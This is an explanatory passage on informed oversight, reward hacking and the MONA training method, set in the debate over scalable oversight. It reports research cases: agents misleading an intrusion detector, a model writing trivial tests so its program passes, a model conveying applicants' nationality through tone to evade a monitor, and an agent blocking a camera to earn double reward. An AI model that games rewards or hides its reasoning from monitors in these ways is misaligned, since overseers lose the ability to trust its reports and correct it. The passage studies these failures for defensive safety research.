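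Christiano later used a higher-stakes example in which an agent defends a computer network. The supervisor rewards the agent when there seems to have been no attack.

| What the agent does | Attacker gets in | Detector raises an alarm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | 0 |
| Closes the gap the attacker uses | no | no | 1 |
| Misleads the detector | yes | no | 1 |

The supervisor sees only whether there was an alarm, so she can't distinguish closing the gap from misleading the detector. Watching the network traffic might not help, because she could see every bit and still not know what the bits do. Relabeling would have the same flaw, because a trainer who labels every run without an alarm "defend the network" would teach both methods.

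The supervisor doesn't have to understand everything about the agent. Christiano gives linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, as an example. Running a regression is much easier than designing the same model by hand, but the resulting model probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

### Whether the danger requires hindsight

In a public exchange with Christiano, the researcher Wei Dai asked why the supervisor couldn't give a low rating to any action she doesn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that an agent trained this way would never take them, so it would fall behind agents with less cautious developers.

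Dai also suggested having the agent explain its actions. Christiano objected that the supervisor sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad. The agent may also have learned complicated patterns from its training data that an explanation would not reveal.

Christiano thought the original problem would return if the supervisor approved an action just because she saw that it had good results, since the agent may know that an apparent success was not a real one. In the network example, the lack of an alarm is a good result that an agent can fake.

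The danger can arise even when the supervisor judges an action without hindsight. Dai had assumed that she would approve an action only if she could foresee its good consequences. But Christiano conceded that people often expect an action to work because similar actions worked before, and that a supervisor needs this kind of reasoning if her agent is to remain competitive. A detector that was fooled last month can therefore influence her approval today, even though she never looks at the outcome of the action she is judging.

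Dai pointed out that a person working without an AI runs the same risk. They might try several ways of protecting their network, find that one stops the alarms, and keep using it without realizing that it only misleads the detector.

Dai's example shows that the problem can arise without hindsight about the current action, but training makes the mistake much more likely. Suppose one possible action in 10,000 silences the detector without stopping the attack. A person who tries 20 actions has a 0.2 percent chance of finding one, while a training run that tries a million will find about a hundred. Christiano had made a similar argument earlier in the exchange, that people usually understand why their own sophisticated decisions work unless they get lucky or run a very powerful search.

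### Rare checks and large penalties

A supervisor who can catch only a few violations could punish those few severely. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the probability of detection. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be larger if it is less certain.

In the plagiarism example, the supervisor compares the essay with a few books chosen at random. Suppose she has a 0.01 chance of picking the book the agent copied. Copying gains the agent 1, which it keeps even if she catches it, and the penalty is F. The average reward for copying is

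1 − 0.01 × F,

which is negative only if F is more than 100. If her chance of finding the book were one in a million, F would have to exceed a million.

This works only if she recognizes a violation when she looks in the right place. With the copied book open, she can see the plagiarism. In the network example, she might look at the bits that mislead the detector and not know what they do. She would then have no chance of detecting the violation, so no penalty would be large enough.

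She also has to know the probability of detection, or at least a lower bound on it. If she sets a penalty of 150 believing the probability is 0.01, but it is really 0.001, copying still earns the agent 0.85 on average.

Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning agents learn mainly from rewards they have received. An agent that could calculate its average reward would avoid copying from the start. But one that learns by trial and error could copy 100 times and still have a 37 percent chance of never being caught, and training would reinforce copying each time it went undetected. The supervisor could add invented cases of plagiarism and penalize them, but the agent might learn to avoid only those kinds of copying.

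Saunders points out two further problems if the agent isn't sure what is forbidden. It may become too cautious, for example by writing about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare because its essay might accidentally resemble one of the many books on Shakespeare. It also has an incentive to choose actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. The supervisor could reduce both problems by adjusting the penalty to the chance of detecting each particular violation, but Saunders admits that she can't realistically be expected to know that chance.

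### Training one step at a time

A trainer can avoid rewarding the agent for plans that the supervisor doesn't understand, instead of trying to detect bad plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA).

Ordinary reinforcement learning favors actions that lead to the highest total of present and future rewards. A good final result therefore reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, even if one of those steps tampered with how the result was measured. MONA trains each step separately, using the objective

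π(s) = argmaxₐ [ r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) ].

In state s, the policy should take the action a with the highest sum of the immediate reward, r_I, and the supervisor's approval, r_A. The approval is her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, which she makes without seeing what happens later. The agent can still learn long plans, but its foresight comes from her approval.

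Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests get a score for being correct, and the program gets a score for passing them.

| Tests | Score for tests | Score for program | Total, used by ordinary training | Used by MONA when training the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| One trivial test, repeated ten times | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

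Ordinary training favors the trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA removes this incentive but doesn't favor the varied tests, because the score for tests ignores variety. A supervisor who prefers varied tests could include this preference in her approval.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval, but not any later state or reward. The agent can still gain by persuading the supervisor that a bad action is good.

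MONA is stricter than the usual form of process supervision, in which developers score each step but rewards for later steps still reinforce earlier ones. An agent trained this way can learn a process that looks good at every step and reaches a high final score by means that nobody notices.

In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say it depends on two assumptions. The first is that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences, which give the agent more opportunities to interfere with the evaluation and can lead to situations no person has experienced. The second is that reward hacking in a single step is usually less dangerous than reward hacking over several steps, partly because the trainer can choose steps small enough to limit their impact.

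Both assumptions can fail. The supervisor of the date program can't judge even a single edit. A single command can also do a lot of damage, such as deleting a database, so the trainer would have to limit what the agent can do in one step as well as how long the step is.

### Trivial tests, hidden nationality and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

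After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA received the same kinds of scores but wrote a program that actually sorted. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did much better on tests that neither model had seen.

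This setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected the training in subtle ways.

In the second experiment, the model summarized an application for a $5,000 loan and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while the difference between income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it in the summary. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was

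0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The model trained with MONA scored about this much. The ordinarily trained model scored nearly perfectly, even though the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1 for both models. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model did much worse, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model's performance hardly changed.

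The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant was a teacher who earned $355 a year more than she spent. The summary mentioned her very low debt-to-income ratio when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when the application described her as English.

A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which in effect rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect that the model tended to avoid the subject even before training. Rewarding outcomes was evidently enough to teach it a hidden method.

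The third experiment resembles Christiano's network example. On a small grid with two boxes, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and earn twice the reward.

Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to block the camera, whereas agents trained with MONA did not. Training with MONA also corrected an agent that initially always blocked the camera. But the approval in this experiment was unusually well informed, because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the task as intended. When they added a lot of noise to the approval, the agent did well only if it was trained to look several steps ahead, though it could still do well without blocking the camera.

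*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the difference between ordinary training and MONA on this grid. It also introduces several ways to learn the approval, as a first step toward testing how well MONA works when the approval is less ideal.

### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

MONA can fail if the approval depends on what the action leads to. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model, had it make the decision, and used the reward it received as the approval for the summary. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen copy based its decisions on that tone.

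Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, from safer to riskier. In the safest, the supervisor asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself. This is very restrictive, because she must be able to complete the plan. They expect it will often be better for her to estimate how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task, without seeing what it does next. In the riskiest, she lets the agent finish and uses the actual result, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

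A prediction market falls in between. Traders could bet on how well each loan summary will work, and their forecasts might be better than the supervisor's. But a trader who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the supervisor would then approve the summary without knowing why traders favored it.

A supervisor who approves what has worked before probably belongs in the middle of this range too. She doesn't observe the outcome of the current action, but past outcomes have shaped her judgment. Christiano conceded this case to Dai. MONA would prevent a later false success from directly reinforcing an earlier step, but it would not correct a supervisor who had already learned to trust a bad method.

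MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote a program with a separate condition for each test case. A length penalty made this a poor strategy in their experiment, but it would be less of a deterrent in the date program, where a line that returns 29 for one pair of dates is short.

Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee good behavior over several steps. A series of actions could end in reward hacking even if each action seemed best to the supervisor. An agent could also have goals that differ from its reward and choose actions that commit it to a plan she would reject.

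### Losing good plans that nobody understands

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a blunder. The move, known as Move 37, turned out to be brilliant. A supervisor who had to approve moves in advance would probably have rejected it, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move.

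How much MONA loses depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the approval for an action equals the future reward expected if an expert took over afterward, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. This gives MONA an advantage over imitation, because the agent can choose a better action than the expert would. If the approval is instead based on the best possible policy taking over, MONA finds an optimal policy.

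The sacrifice would make little sense in Go or chess, where winning is the whole goal. On other tasks, a strategy that nobody understands might be excellent, or it might exploit a mistake in the reward. MONA excludes both kinds, which the supervisor may not be able to tell apart.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, but warned against using a monitor's verdict as part of the reward in ordinary training, because training could remove the misbehavior the monitor catches and leave the kind it misses. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic. But they thought MONA might already be worthwhile where developers could not tolerate even rare hidden failures.

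### Foresight and hindsight compared

Farquhar and colleagues exclude outcomes from the approval because an agent can take earlier steps to make an outcome look better than it is. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation addresses nearly the opposite concern, that a chatbot can mislead raters who have to predict the outcome themselves.

Each method fails on the other's main example. The shop's chatbot takes only a single step to claim falsely that a television has 8K resolution. A rater who doesn't know the truth will approve the advice, and MONA will reinforce it. In the loan experiment, seeing the outcome would not expose the hidden use of nationality. Decisions based on nationality are always right according to the data, so a rater who saw the results would have even more reason to approve the summaries.

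Hindsight feedback assumes that the rater can recognize a bad outcome and that the agent hasn't been able to distort what she sees. MONA assumes that she can predict well enough which steps are useful, and that her mistakes about single steps will mostly be harmless. Neither method requires her to be able to do the whole task herself.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that it will be safer to rely on foresight for future superhuman models and to use other methods, such as scalable oversight, to counter reward hacking in single steps. But hindsight seems better for a chatbot that sells televisions, because the chatbot can't change the televisions' features.

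### Whether people can check what they cannot do

All these proposals depend on how well a supervisor can check work she couldn't have produced. Leike is optimistic. People who could never build a smartphone can still decide which one they prefer, and he argues that academic research, including alignment research, is also easier to evaluate than to produce.

Leike plans to extend, in stages, what people can evaluate. They first train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate alone, then use it to help them evaluate harder ones, and so on. He hopes one such assistant could help people obtain alignment research with no flaws that they could confirm if someone pointed them out.

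Some evidence supports the early stages. In an experiment Leike describes, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a language model, although he calls the effect subtle. To measure progress, he proposes that researchers put a subtle flaw in a real answer, show people either the original or the altered version, and compare how often people find the flaw with and without an assistant. An audience member objected that an assistant might detect signs of the editing instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be a problem.

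He also expects evaluation to get worse at the higher stages, and gives economic policy as an example of something people may not be good at judging. A model might even learn to recognize which tasks its evaluators can't check, and act without constraint on those.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is more pessimistic about research. It considers a plan to have AI agents establish that the next generation of AI is safe. Some of that work, such as computer-checked proofs, has clear standards. But much of it consists of what the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks," such as deciding how much a test on a small model reveals about a larger one. These tasks have no clear standard, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed.

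On such tasks, human approval does not show that the work is correct. Training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those they are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. People may be unable to evaluate some of the agents' arguments.

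Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then ten papers find it safe. A safe model would always pass the tests in each paper, and an unsafe one would have a 30 percent chance of passing. If the papers are independent, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to about six in a million. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that makes any model look safe, it is about 9 percent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI-generated research will have more correlated errors than human research, because the agents share weights, data and training methods.

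The two positions are partly compatible. Leike claims that checking is easier than doing, which can be true even of a task that is too hard to check reliably. Both sides regard scalable oversight as a promising way to improve on unaided human judgment, and they differ mainly on how much it will help. If an assistant points out a bug, the supervisor can confirm it. But if it finds nothing wrong with a safety argument, she is in the same position as with the picture of the cat, because she has no short proof that the argument is free of flaws.

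Mistakes in choosing a smartphone are also easy to correct, because the buyer can return it. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

This problem would also affect an agent trained with MONA to do safety research. The training would give it no incentive to set up a false result several steps in advance. But if its supervisor can't tell a sound research plan from a merely persuasive one, she will reward both.
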